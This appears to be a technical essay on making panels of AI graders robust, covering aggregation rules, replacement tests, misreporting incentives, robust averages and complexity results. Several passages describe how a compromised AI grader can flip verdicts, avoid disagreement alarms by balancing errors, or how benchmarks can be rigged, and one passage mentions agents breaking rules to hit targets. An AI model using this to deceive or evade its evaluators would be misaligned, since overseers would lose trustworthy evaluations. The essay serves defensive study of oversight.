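| Always answers yes | 95.1% | 83.2% | 18.3% | 12.7% |

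If one grader answers at random, the premise-based panel is exactly as accurate as a single working grader. A grader that always answers no makes the panel reject more good outputs, and one that always answers yes makes it accept many more faulty ones.

An adversary who knows the other sheets can't push the pass rates beyond those in the last two rows. When a verdict requires every criterion, an extra yes can't turn a pass into a fail under either rule, so always answering yes is the best way to get a pass. Knowing the other sheets lets the adversary answer normally whenever its vote wouldn't matter, which makes the corruption harder to notice.

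Knowing the other graders' votes helps a compromised grader more under other rubrics. Suppose the verdict is whether a response and its reference document agree about a drug's safety, and the panel votes separately on what each text says. If the other two graders agree about the document but disagree about the response, the compromised grader casts the deciding vote on the response. To make the verdict "agree", it has to know how the others voted on the document (own example).

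### Replacing a grader and dropping one

The replacement test covers every kind of compromised grader. It takes one grader at a time, replaces its sheet with every admissible sheet, leaves the other sheets alone and recomputes the collective verdict. The panel passes the test on an output if the verdict never changes. In symbols, if F is the aggregation rule and x₁, …, xₙ are the sheets, then

F(x₁, …, y, …, xₙ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)

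for every grader i and every admissible sheet y put in place of xᵢ.

The robustness radius is the smallest number of graders whose sheets must change for the verdict to change. A panel passes the replacement test exactly when its radius is at least 2. Neither measure requires correct answers, so a panel can have a large radius and still be wrong.

Dropping one grader and merging the remaining sheets is a weaker test than replacing that grader's sheet. Dropping a grader changes the margin by one vote, while replacing its vote can change the margin by two. If five graders vote three to two, dropping one from the majority leaves a tie, but replacing that grader's vote reverses the verdict. A compromised grader can also produce any result that dropping it would produce, by submitting the sheet the remaining graders would choose. This holds for majority voting on criteria or verdicts and for the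 median rule (own derivation).

The difference affects how to read a stability claim in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark puts AI agents in 40 simulated workplace scenarios where breaking a rule can help them reach a performance target. Four judges score the severity of each agent's misconduct from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation. Li and colleagues call this median stable to changes in a single judge because, in 96.5% of runs, at least three judges agree on whether the score reaches 3.

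Given that agreement, dropping a judge would rarely change the result. When judges split three to one, any three of them give the same majority. But replacing a judge can change the result. The scores 3, 3, 3 and 1 have a median of 3, and changing one of the 3s to 0 lowers it to 2 (own example).

Pairs of judges agree on 86.5% to 95.1% of runs, depending on the pair, which implies that 8% to 20% of runs split three to one. A single judge could always change a two-to-two split and could change some of the three-to-one splits. The share of runs that fail the replacement test is therefore between 3.5% and about 23% (own calculation, assuming all the rates cover the same runs).

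Li and colleagues exclude a judge's scores when it assesses its own model. They report that including those scores would have changed the classification of only 6 of 318 runs. This is reassuring about judges favouring their own models, but it doesn't show how much the results could change if a judge could give any answer.

### How many graders it takes under each rule

Under the conclusion-based rule, one grader can change the result only when the two sides differ by a single vote, because replacing one vote changes the number of pass votes by at most one. Shu proves this for any odd panel and calls such votes pivotal. If the two sides differ by m votes, the robustness radius is (m + 1)/2. A six-to-one vote among seven graders has a radius of 3 (own derivation).

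Even panels behave less symmetrically than odd ones. If six graders vote and a tie counts as a fail, one grader can change a 4–2 pass to a fail by switching its vote, but it can't change a 4–2 fail to a pass, because either switch produces a 3–3 tie.

Under the premise-based rule, there are more points at which one vote can change the result. Suppose an output must meet four criteria, and 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the five graders accept them, respectively. The output passes, but any of the three graders who accepted the first criterion could make it fail by rejecting that criterion instead. For an odd panel of n graders, the radius of a pass is the smallest number of yes votes on any required criterion minus (n − 1)/2, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in this example (own derivation).

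Turning a fail into a pass is harder for one compromised grader, because every failing criterion must be exactly one vote short and that grader must have rejected all of them. If two criteria each fail by three votes to two, at least one grader must have rejected both, because two groups of three in a panel of five must overlap. With three such criteria, there may be no grader who rejected all of them. For example, graders 1, 2 and 3 might reject the first criterion, graders 3, 4 and 5 the second, and graders 1, 2 and 4 the third. Replacing one grader then can't produce a pass, but replacing graders 1 and 3 can (own example). In larger panels, finding the smallest group of graders whose replacement would make every criterion pass can take a lot of computation.

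The table shows the results of the replacement test for the cleaning product. Grader 1 accepted everything, grader 2 found the advice accurate but unsafe, and grader 3 found it safe but inaccurate (own calculation).

| Rule | Verdict | Graders who could change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Pass | Any of the three |
| Conclusion-based | Fail | Grader 2 or 3 |
| Median rule, equal weights | Tie | Grader 1 could force a fail; grader 2 or 3 could force either verdict |
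| Veto | Fail | None |

Under the veto rule, graders 2 and 3 would both have to change their answers for the output to pass. But when a veto panel passes an output, any single grader could have blocked it. The rule therefore protects well against a compromised grader that passes dangerous outputs, but offers no protection against one that blocks good outputs. That may suit a safety filter, but in a training run, one broken grader could eliminate nearly all the reward.

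The premise-based rule gives a single grader more ways to change the result, but in a large panel its passes can still be harder for one grader to overturn. In the model with five criteria and 90% accuracy, a panel of nine graders using this rule passes 96% of good outputs by margins that no single grader could overturn. Under the conclusion-based rule the figure is only 46%, because votes on the verdict are often close. With three graders it is 21% under either rule, because one grader could overturn any pass unless all three accept every criterion (own calculation).

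### Misreporting a criterion to change the verdict

The premise-based rule can reward a grader for misreporting its own assessment. Grader 2 concluded that the cleaning advice should fail, but under this rule the panel passes it by two votes to one on each criterion. If grader 2 also marks the advice inaccurate, submitting (0,0,0) instead of (1,0,0), the panel votes two to one that the advice is inaccurate, and the output fails. Under the conclusion-based rule, grader 2 gains nothing by misreporting, because its true scores already count as a vote to fail.

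Dietrich and List (2007) studied this difference in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their judgments. Dietrich and List found that conclusion-based voting is less vulnerable than premise-based voting. Premise-based voting is strategy-proof only for "reason-oriented" people, who care about the panel's answers on the criteria. For "outcome-oriented" people, who care only about the verdict, the two rules produce the same judgments in equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing their report. For example, if graders 2 and 3 both submit (0,0,0) for the cleaning product to secure a fail, the premise-based panel reaches the same verdict as a vote on the verdict itself (own example).

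An AI grader can have this effect without acting strategically. A language model that forms a bad overall impression and then marks every criterion down submits the same (0,0,0) sheet as an outcome-oriented voter. If all the graders work this way, a premise-based panel becomes a conclusion-based panel in practice, although its records still appear to contain separate reasons (own observation).

Some rules remove the incentive to misreport. Endriss and colleagues cite a result by Dietrich and List about rules that are independent, as defined earlier, and monotonic, meaning that an extra vote for an answer never causes the panel to abandon it. Under such a rule, a grader never gains by misreporting if it prefers results that differ from its own sheet on as few criteria as possible. Its answer on one criterion can't affect the others, and a false answer can only move the panel away from its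 true answer on that criterion.

Majority voting on every question, including the verdict, is independent and monotonic, but it can produce results that violate the rubric. The premise-based rule produces results that fit the rubric, but it isn't independent, because votes on accuracy can change the verdict. The veto rule is independent, monotonic and consistent when a verdict requires every criterion, so it also resists misreporting (own observation).

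Strategy-proofness means only that a grader gains no advantage by misreporting its judgment. It doesn't limit what a compromised grader can change. Majority voting on a single question is strategy-proof, but if three graders split two to one, a compromised grader on the majority side can reverse the result by switching its vote.

### The best report under the median rule

The median rule isn't independent, and a grader can gain by misreporting. For the cleaning product, grader 2's honest sheet leads to a three-way tie, and one of the tied sheets passes the output. If grader 2 submits (0,0,0) instead, the rule returns (0,1,0) and the output fails. That result marks the advice as safe but inaccurate, the opposite of what grader 2 found on both criteria (own calculation).

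However, if a compromised grader wants the panel to return a particular sheet t, its best report is t itself. Let D(x) be the total distance from a candidate sheet x to the other graders' sheets. If the compromised grader submits y, the lead of t over a rival x is

D(x) − D(t) + d(x, y) − d(t, y).

The compromised grader controls only the last two terms. By the triangle inequality, going from x to y directly is never longer than going through t, so d(x, y) ≤ d(x, t) + d(t, y). Therefore

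d(x, y) − d(t, y) ≤ d(x, t).

Submitting t reaches this limit against every rival at once, so if it doesn't make the panel choose t, no other sheet will. The same argument applies to a group of compromised graders, which should all submit t, and to criteria with different positive weights. It also shows that submitting an inconsistent sheet gives a compromised grader no extra power to make the panel choose a particular consistent one (own derivation).

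Squared distances don't satisfy the triangle inequality, so they can reward exaggeration. Suppose three of five graders submit (1,1,1), a fourth submits (0,0,0), and the fifth wants the panel to return (1,0,0). If the fifth grader reports (1,0,0), that sheet ties with (1,1,1), so the output may still pass. If it reports (0,0,0) instead, the tie is between (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), which both fail (own example).

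The replacement test is very short for the most common kind of rubric, in which an output passes only if it meets every one of several otherwise independent criteria. Only the all-yes sheet passes an output, so submitting it is the best way to get a pass under the median rule. To get a fail, the all-no sheet is at least as effective as any other, because it gives each failing sheet the largest possible lead over the all-yes sheet. These two sheets also suffice for the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. With twenty criteria, the test therefore has to try two sheets per grader instead of 1,048,576 (own derivation). Other rubrics may require trying many more than two.

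### How often one vote decides a real panel's verdict

Shu's experiment shows how often real votes are close enough for one grader to change the result. Seven language models wrote programs to solve problems from two collections, and seven other models judged whether each program was correct. The reference answers came from running the full set of tests. The judges split four to three on 525 of the 3,241 programs, or 16.2%. The share of one-vote splits was about 12% for a nine-judge panel on the same programs and 27% for seven judges on a harder collection.

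A particular judge could change fewer verdicts than these figures suggest, because it can reverse a verdict only when it is on the winning side of a close vote. On average, each of the seven judges could have reversed about 9% of the verdicts. If one judge had reversed every correct verdict it could, the panel's accuracy would have fallen from 82.4% to about 76.7%, on average across the judges (own calculation).

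The panel was also wrong more often on close votes, with errors on 38% of the programs where it split four to three and 14% of the others (own calculation). The replacement test therefore gives some warning of errors, but 370 of the panel's 569 errors had wider margins and would have passed.

Shu was studying how to improve a panel, so the experiment replaced a randomly chosen judge's vote with a more accurate one, which came from running only 20% of the tests on each program. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the close votes and didn't change on any others, which raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%. The panel's estimated number of effective votes barely changed, so that average can't show where replacing one vote will help or harm.

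The result also suggests that a developer can use the replacement test to reserve a resource-intensive check for close votes. When the partial tests replaced a judge on the winning side of each close vote, accuracy reached 85.6%, with the tests used on 16.2% of programs. However, the partial tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best single judge 87.2%, so this approach makes sense only if the developer has another reason to keep the panel.

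These judges gave a single yes or no, but a rubric with several criteria may produce more passes that one grader could reverse. Suppose an output passes five criteria, each with an independent 16% chance of having passed by only one vote. Under the premise-based rule, one grader could then reverse 58% of such passes (own calculation). The share would be smaller if close votes tended to occur on the same outputs.

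### Averages that limit extreme scores

When graders return scores, a single extreme score can pull the panel's average far from the others. Acharya and colleagues analyse this with the Huber contamination model, a standard model in robust statistics. Each judge i usually gives scores centred on the true score, but with probability αᵢ it gives a corrupted score that could be anything. If mᵢ is the average of judge i's corrupted scores, the expected average of N judges is

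true score + (1/N) Σ αᵢ(mᵢ − true score).

If the software accepts scores outside the rubric's scale, mᵢ can be arbitrarily large, so one judge can move the average by any amount. Adding judges doesn't prevent this, because a larger corrupted score can offset the division by a larger N. If scores must stay within a scale from 0 to 4, one of three judges can move the average by at most 4/3 of a point (own calculation), which is still serious.

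RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median. It treats each judge's scores on all the criteria as a point and finds the location with the smallest total straight-line distance to those points. The calculation starts from the ordinary average, then repeatedly takes a weighted average in which each judge's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate. It stops when the estimate settles, and judges far from that estimate end up with little weight.

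A theorem they take from earlier work limits the damage. If a share 1 − α of the judges are within distance r of the true scores, and α is below one half, the geometric median is within

r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the true scores, wherever the other judges are. With one bad judge out of three, this is about 1.15r, and with two out of five, about 1.34r (own calculation). The theorem doesn't say how likely the remaining judges are to be close to the truth. Acharya and colleagues also derive a bound on that probability, but they acknowledge that it tells you little about panels of three judges whose errors are correlated.

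The experiments tested RoPoLL on three collections of rated responses, using panels of three judges. They replaced individual scores at random, at rates of up to 50%, with four kinds of simulated fault: zeros on every criterion, scores reversed from high to low, random choices between the lowest and highest score on each criterion, and values mostly far outside the scale. The measure was root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily than small ones.

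The benefit of using the geometric median instead of the average depended heavily on the type of fault. When random extremes replaced 30% of scores on the HelpSteer 2 data set, a panel of small judges had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Mistral-Large-3, a single model with about 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55 with the same faults. When the faults were zeros or reversed scores, the errors with the geometric median and the average were within about 0.3 of each other.

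The largest gap is less informative about a well-run panel. With 40% of scores replaced by out-of-scale values, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2, both useless on a scale from 0 to 4. At that rate, at least two of the three judges have faulty scores on 35% of responses, which is more than the geometric median can tolerate. Rejecting scores outside the scale would have removed nearly all of these faults before merging (own calculation and observation).

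In a control experiment, Acharya and colleagues replaced the faulty scores with true scores plus a small amount of random noise. Errors fell under every method as they inserted more of these scores, and the average did slightly better than the geometric median. Averaging is the best method for such independent, unbiased noise because the errors tend to cancel out. Without any inserted faults, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the average's, though the difference was usually much smaller.

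The experiments study occasional faults that could occur in any judge, so they don't directly test one permanently compromised grader. Apart from the parsing failures counted beforehand, the faults were also artificial. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test against naturally occurring failures.

### Robust scores and the rubric's logic

A robust average, such as the geometric median, can still violate the rubric. The three sheets for the cleaning product, (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), are equally far apart when treated as points in space, so their geometric median is their ordinary average, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Rounding each number gives (1,1,0), which the rubric excludes (own calculation).

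The geometric median preserves one common kind of constraint. If each judge's total is the same fixed weighted sum of its criterion scores, the panel's total will be too, because the geometric median is always a weighted average of the judges' score sheets (own derivation). The issue-by-issue median doesn't guarantee this. When a verdict is defined by joining basic criteria with "and", a developer can apply the geometric median only to those criteria, round the results and then derive the verdict from them.

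Even then, the panel may fail the replacement test. In robust statistics, the breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate without limit. For the geometric median it is at least one half, the best possible for methods of this kind. Acharya and colleagues note that with three judges, the geometric median can therefore withstand one corrupted judge but not two. But a verdict can change even when the estimate moves only slightly. In my own example, three judges score an output 2, 3 and 4, and the pass mark is 3, so the median passes it. Changing the 4 to 0 lowers the median to 2, and the output fails. The estimate hasn't broken down, but its robustness radius is only 1.

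### Detecting a bad grader without correct answers

The replacement test checks one output at a time. Across many outputs, disagreement between graders can prove that at least one of them is performing badly, even if nobody knows the correct answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this idea to build alarms. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every grader on every label, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of correct answers would allow all the graders to meet it.

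Suppose two graders assess the same 100 outputs. Grader A passes 90 of them and grader B passes 40. The developer requires each grader to pass more than 80% of the good outputs and fail more than 80% of the bad ones. Grader B passes only 40 outputs, so it can meet the requirement only if fewer than 50 are good. Grader A fails only 10, so it can meet the requirement only if fewer than 12.5 are bad. If both graders met the requirement, there would be fewer than 63 outputs in total. There are 100, so at least one grader must have missed it (own example).

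For two graders giving yes/no verdicts, the alarm can be computed from their pass rates. If the rates differ by g, at least one grader is right on no more than 1 − g of the good outputs or no more than 1 − g of the bad ones. In Shu's experiment, the strictest and most lenient judges had rejection rates 42.1 percentage points apart. So regardless of the test results, at least one of them was no more than 57.9% accurate on the correct programs or on the incorrect ones (own calculation).

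Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a benchmark for language-model judges. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is the combined vote of the benchmark's human authors. Each grader either chose one response as better or declared a tie.

| Grader | First response better | Second response better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

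The paper reports that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46%, but these counts justify an alarm only above two thirds (own calculation). If the correct labels were 6 for the first response, 15 for the second and 4 ties, both graders could be right at least two thirds of the time on every label. Even a correctly calculated threshold only sets an upper limit on how good the worse grader could be. Corrada-Emmanuel puts GPT-4's accuracy on ties at about 14%, measured against labels chosen by human experts.

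The alarm doesn't identify which grader is at fault. It also relies on there being correct answers, so if the rubric is ambiguous, two competent graders may disagree enough to set it off. It can't detect errors that graders share, since two graders that pass everything never disagree. A compromised grader can avoid setting off the simple version, which uses only pass rates, by making equal numbers of errors in each direction. If it wrongly passes five outputs in every hundred and wrongly fails another five, its pass rate doesn't change.

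## When robustness can be computed

If an output must meet every one of several independent criteria, the replacement test needs only two sheets per grader. Other rubrics may require a search through every consistent sheet, and each extra yes/no criterion can double the number of sheets. Complexity theory studies how fast such a search grows and when a shortcut exists.

### Finding a report and checking it

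A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the input size. Counting a panel's votes is in P. The work of trying every sheet grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so that method is not polynomial.

Many questions about robustness are about whether a compromised grader could submit a report that changes the result. Under the premise-based rule, anyone who proposes such a report can prove that it works by recounting the votes. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check suitable evidence for a yes answer in polynomial time. The hardest of these are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

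Under the median rule, the question is whether a compromised grader that wants the output to fail can find a report that brings some failing sheet closer to the panel than every passing sheet. Even checking a proposed report means searching through the passing sheets. Questions like this belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". At this level, the class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions that start with "there is", and Π₂ᵖ contains those that start with "for every". Just below them, the class Θ₂ᵖ contains problems that can be solved in polynomial time given instant answers to a small number of NP questions.

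Four tasks matter for a panel. The developer first has to compute the panel's result. The manipulation problem is to decide whether one grader can get a result it prefers by misreporting its judgments. The bribery problem is to decide whether an outsider can get a preferred result by dictating the sheets of up to k graders. Finally, a rubric author may want to know whether majority voting on every question is safe, meaning that the rubric has the median property. The replacement test checks whether bribery with k = 1 can change the verdict, and the robustness radius is the smallest k for which bribery can change it.

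### Results for each rule

The table combines results by Endriss and colleagues with results from *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* on manipulation and bribery under the median rule. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The results for the premise-based rule assume that the basic criteria don't constrain each other and that the rubric's definitions mention only those criteria.

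| Task | Majority voting on every question | Premise-based rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the result | In P | In P | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Manipulation by one grader | Never possible | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Bribery of up to k graders | Not classified in either paper | In NP (own derivation) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check that every result will be consistent | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Always consistent | Always consistent |

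Manipulation here means that a grader misreports its sheet to get a result that differs from its true sheet on fewer questions than if it had reported honestly. Majority voting rules this out, as the previous section explained, but a compromised grader can still reverse a close vote.

Endriss and colleagues prove that manipulating the premise-based rule is hard by constructing a panel of three graders. Two of them disagree on almost every basic criterion, so the third decides those criteria alone. That grader can improve the result only if some combination of answers satisfies a formula in the definition of the verdict. Determining whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If the verdict requires every criterion, the problem is trivial, because answering yes to everything satisfies it. The problem becomes hard only when the definition makes any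 passing combination hard to find, and few rubric authors would want such a definition.

Computing the median rule's result is harder because the developer has to find the smallest possible total distance. Binary search can do this, with each query checking whether any consistent sheet has a total of at most K. With nine graders and 21 questions, the total can't exceed 189, so eight queries find the minimum (own calculation). One more query, with the verdict fixed as a pass, shows whether a passing sheet reaches that minimum. Each query is an NP problem, which places the task in Θ₂ᵖ.

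Endriss and colleagues show that the task is as hard as any in that class by using the Kemeny rule for rankings, whose complexity other researchers had already classified. This case can occur in practice, since graders that rank ten outputs can submit any of 3,628,800 rankings. Endriss and colleagues suggest adapting existing search methods for Kemeny rankings.

The results for manipulation and bribery under the median rule hold for five ways of treating ties, and also when the manipulator or briber cares about only one answer, such as the verdict. The hardness proof for bribery uses only three graders. Their original result excludes the desired answer, and the question is whether replacing just one sheet can make the panel accept it. If that answer is the verdict, this is exactly the replacement test (own observation). The same paper shows that choosing which criteria to add or delete to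 secure a given answer is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

As shown earlier, under the median rule a compromised grader that wants the panel to return a particular sheet should submit that sheet, so testing one target takes one computation of the panel's result. This makes the search smaller but doesn't remove it, because a grader that only wants a fail can target any failing sheet, and there may be exponentially many of them.

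The proof of the Π₂ᵖ result for majority voting uses rubrics whose definitions contain propositions that the graders never answer, for example by making a verdict depend on an unlisted fact. If the rules mention only the rubric's own questions, the test is easier (own derivation). First, a satisfiability solver checks, for each pair of answers to different questions, whether the rubric excludes that pair. Then it checks whether any sheet breaks the rubric without containing an excluded pair. Majority voting is safe exactly when no such sheet exists.

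For the cleaning product's rubric, the excluded pairs are {v, not a} and {v, not s}. The sheet (1,1,0) breaks the rubric but contains neither pair, so majority voting is unsafe. Checking a rubric with twenty criteria and a verdict takes at most 841 solver calls (own calculation). Each call is an NP problem in general, but modern solvers handle most problems of this size very quickly.

### Rubrics that make the median rule easy

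Computation can also be easier when a rubric uses only simple kinds of rule. De Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, argues that the general results give too negative a picture because they allow any logical formula as a constraint. He looks for restricted forms that can still express useful rules.

Two of these forms consist of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several answers to hold. A two-literal clause contains two answers, as in "v requires a", which means "not v, or a". A Horn clause can contain more, but at most one may be a yes. The rule "a and s together imply v" is a Horn clause because it means "not a, or not s, or v".

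| Form of the constraints | Computing the median rule | Computing the ranked-agenda rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two-literal clauses | In P | In P |
| Horn clauses | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | In P |
| Decomposable circuits | In P | In P |

The ranked-agenda rule takes the answers in order of support and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. A fixed order breaks ties. For the cleaning product, the three majority answers have two votes each, so the output passes if the tie-breaking order puts accuracy and safety first and fails if it puts the verdict first (own example). The rule is fast whenever software can quickly check a partial sheet for consistency, as it can for Horn clauses.

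When the rubric's constraints are all two-literal clauses, the majority sheet is always consistent, so an odd-sized panel can use it as the median result. The other tasks also become easy (own derivation). The rubric needs no further safety test, and one grader can reverse a verdict exactly when it was decided by one vote. A grader on the winning side can do this by copying the sheet of a grader on the losing side, since that sheet is already consistent.

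When the constraints are Horn clauses, the safety test with a solver takes only polynomial time, because checking partial sheets is fast (own derivation). The median rule stays hard because it requires finding the best consistent sheet, not just any. Some rules are hard even when the criteria have no logical connection. De Haan proves that MaxHam, which minimizes the largest distance between any grader and the result, is Θ₂ᵖ-complete in that case.

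De Haan's third form, a decomposable circuit, builds the rubric from "and" and "or" nodes, with a yes or a no to one question at each end point. The parts joined by an "and" must not share a question, so software can work out the best result for each part separately and add them. The cleaning product's rubric is the circuit

(a and s and v) or (not v and (not a or not s)).

To find the median result, the algorithm first gives the majority answer to each question a penalty of 0 and the minority answer a penalty equal to the difference in votes. For the cleaning product, "yes" to accuracy and safety and "no" to the verdict have a penalty of 0, while the opposite answers have a penalty of 1 each. The algorithm then works upwards, adding penalties at "and" and taking the smallest at "or" (own calculation).

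| Part of the circuit | Calculation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| a and s and v | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| not a or not s | min(1, 1) | 1 |
| not v and (not a or not s) | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Whole circuit | min(1, 1) | 1 |

The inconsistent majority sheet has a total distance of 3, so the closest consistent sheet has a total distance of 3 + 1 = 4, as in the earlier table. The passing and failing branches both reach this minimum, so the verdict is tied. De Haan maximizes scores instead of minimizing distances, but the method is the same.

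Setting the majority answers to 0 matters because some branches leave out a question. The branch "not v and not a", for example, doesn't mention safety. Adding the plain numbers of disagreeing graders for this branch would give 1 + 2 = 3, which omits the one grader that rated the output unsafe. With the adjusted numbers, the safety question takes its majority answer and adds 0, and the starting total of 3 already includes that grader's disagreement.

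Any rubric can be written as such a circuit, but the circuit may be exponentially large. Because compiling the clauses into a circuit is hard, De Haan suggests doing it once, with existing software, before anyone submits a judgment. This suits AI graders because a developer often applies one rubric to thousands of outputs (own observation). A large circuit would still slow down every computation that uses it.

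Some useful constraints always have small circuits. De Haan's example is a vote on which projects to fund within a budget. The circuit processes the projects in order and tracks only how much money the group has spent, not which projects it chose. A rubric that allows at most three of twenty labels works the same way. Its circuit needs about 80 decision points to represent 1,351 consistent sheets (own calculation).

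For constraints written as clauses, de Haan also considers a graph that links each clause to the questions it contains. If the graph is close to a tree, software can build a circuit of manageable size. When a verdict requires every criterion to be met, its definition has such a graph, however many criteria there are (own derivation). The definition consists entirely of Horn clauses, but the general result for Horn clauses is too pessimistic for this common rubric.

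De Haan's paper is about computing results and doesn't cover manipulation or bribery. With a small circuit, a developer can check one proposed report quickly but may still have to try very many.

### What a computer can check in practice

The number of criteria matters more in practice than the complexity class. Suppose a rubric has 12 free criteria, which can be answered in any combination, and a verdict that follows from them. It has 2¹², or 4,096, consistent sheets. To run the replacement test under the median rule, a developer can compare every possible report with every possible result, which takes about 17 million steps per grader (own calculation). An ordinary computer can do this in well under a second.

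A faster method avoids comparing every pair (own derivation). It keeps a table with one entry for every possible sheet, including the inconsistent ones. The entry for a consistent sheet starts as its total distance from the other graders, and the entry for an inconsistent sheet starts as infinity. The method then takes one question at a time and compares each entry with the entry for the sheet that differs only on that question. If the other entry plus 1 is smaller, that sum replaces the current entry. After the last question, each entry is the smallest total distance any result would have if the compromised grader submitted that sheet.

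The developer runs this once with only the passing sheets as possible results and once with only the failing ones. For each report, the run with the smaller entry gives the panel's verdict. The table compares the two methods for one grader and one output (own calculation).

| Free criteria | Consistent sheets | Steps to compare all pairs | Steps for one run of the faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
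| 12 | 4,096 | 17 million | 106,000 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 44 million |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 281 trillion | 839 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.2 quintillion | 67 billion |

At a billion steps per second, comparing all pairs takes 18 minutes for 20 criteria and 37 years for 30. One run of the faster method takes about a minute for 30 criteria but uses a table with over two billion entries. For larger rubrics, or for many outputs with around 30 criteria, the developer needs a method that doesn't list every sheet.

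One option is integer programming, which finds the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints. Endriss and colleagues show how to express the median rule this way, as part of a proof, though they report no running times. If a, s and v are each 0 or 1, the definition of "acceptable" becomes

v ≤ a, v ≤ s and a + s ≤ v + 1.

For the cleaning product, the total distance from the panel is 5 − a − s + v. The last constraint means that a + s − v is at most 1, so the total is at least 4 (own calculation). A solver can use bounds like this to rule out many sheets at once, but it may still take exponential time on a badly structured rubric.

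The median rule can also be written as a MaxSAT problem (own formulation). MaxSAT is a version of the satisfiability problem in which hard clauses must hold and soft clauses carry a penalty if they don't. The rubric's rules become hard clauses, and the panel's majority answers become soft clauses, with each vote margin as the penalty. For the cleaning product, the smallest total penalty is 1, the same extra penalty that the circuit gave.

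One run of either kind of solver finds the panel's result, but the replacement test also has to search over reports. A developer can do this by alternating between two searches (own derivation). To test whether a grader can turn a pass into a fail, the first search looks for a failing sheet that would beat every passing sheet found so far if the grader submitted it. The second computes the panel's result with that sheet as the grader's report. If a passing sheet still wins or ties, it is added to the list of sheets to beat, and the first search runs again. The loop ends when a report succeeds or no candidate remains. It must end because each round adds a new passing sheet to the list, but it may need exponentially many rounds. Endriss and colleagues mention two kinds of software for problems at the second level, solvers for quantified Boolean formulas and answer-set programming, which they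 suggest for the safety test.

Finding the robustness radius adds a search over groups of graders. Nine graders give only 511 groups (own calculation), so the number of groups is rarely the main problem. But if several sheets can change at once, the number of combinations of reports grows much faster. The earlier result about the best report also covers groups, so under the median rule the developer only has to try giving every grader in a group the same sheet.

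### Rigging a benchmark and overseeing other agents

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in which a developer trains a model on some of a benchmark's datasets to put the model at the top of the leaderboard. They treat the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a dataset resembles bribing a voter to move one candidate up, at a fixed price for each voter. Finding the cheapest set of datasets that puts the model first is NP-hard if the leaderboard uses the Borda count, which gives a model more points the higher it ranks on each dataset. The problem is also NP-hard for mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats, because the two rules produce the same ranking when no models tie on a dataset.

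Despite this result, Gordienko and colleagues calculated exactly how many datasets a developer would need on two real benchmarks. They took each model in turn as the one to promote and assumed that training on a dataset could put that model first on it. The table gives the median number of datasets across models.

| Benchmark | Models | Datasets | Needed under arithmetic mean | Needed under mean win rate |
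|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 22 |

On both benchmarks, a developer would have to train on far more datasets to manipulate the result under mean win rate than under the arithmetic mean. The protection comes from this larger number, which also makes detection more likely, rather than from the difficulty of finding the datasets. NP-hardness alone would not protect a benchmark if training on two easily found datasets were enough.

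The required number of datasets resembles a robustness radius, but it doesn't show how many AI graders someone would have to compromise, because the leaderboard differs from a grading panel. The developer can only raise one model's position on a dataset, while a compromised grader can submit any sheet. The leaderboard also has no rubric linking one dataset's result to another's.

A second recent and more favourable result comes from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026), which studies systems where agents decide in sequence and some outcomes are harmful. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A system has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents. In the paper's example, six factories release waste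 into three lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories use it. If three AI agents control two factories each, and the factories' decisions come in a suitable order, at least two of the agents could have prevented any such harm.

Mohsen and Naumov give a polynomial-time algorithm that determines whether reassigning decisions among agents can achieve k-oversight and, if so, finds an assignment. They also prove that k agents are enough whenever k-oversight is possible. In the example with six factories, two agents can therefore provide two-oversight.

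The algorithm takes as input a graph of every stage of the decision process, so this doesn't provide a fast replacement test. Three graders that submit sheets in turn, each choosing from the 2²⁰ possible sheets of a twenty-criterion rubric, could produce about 10¹⁸ sequences. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of that graph can still take time exponential in the number of criteria (own observation). The setting also has no votes or logical constraints between criteria, and its agents can see earlier decisions, whereas graders usually work separately.

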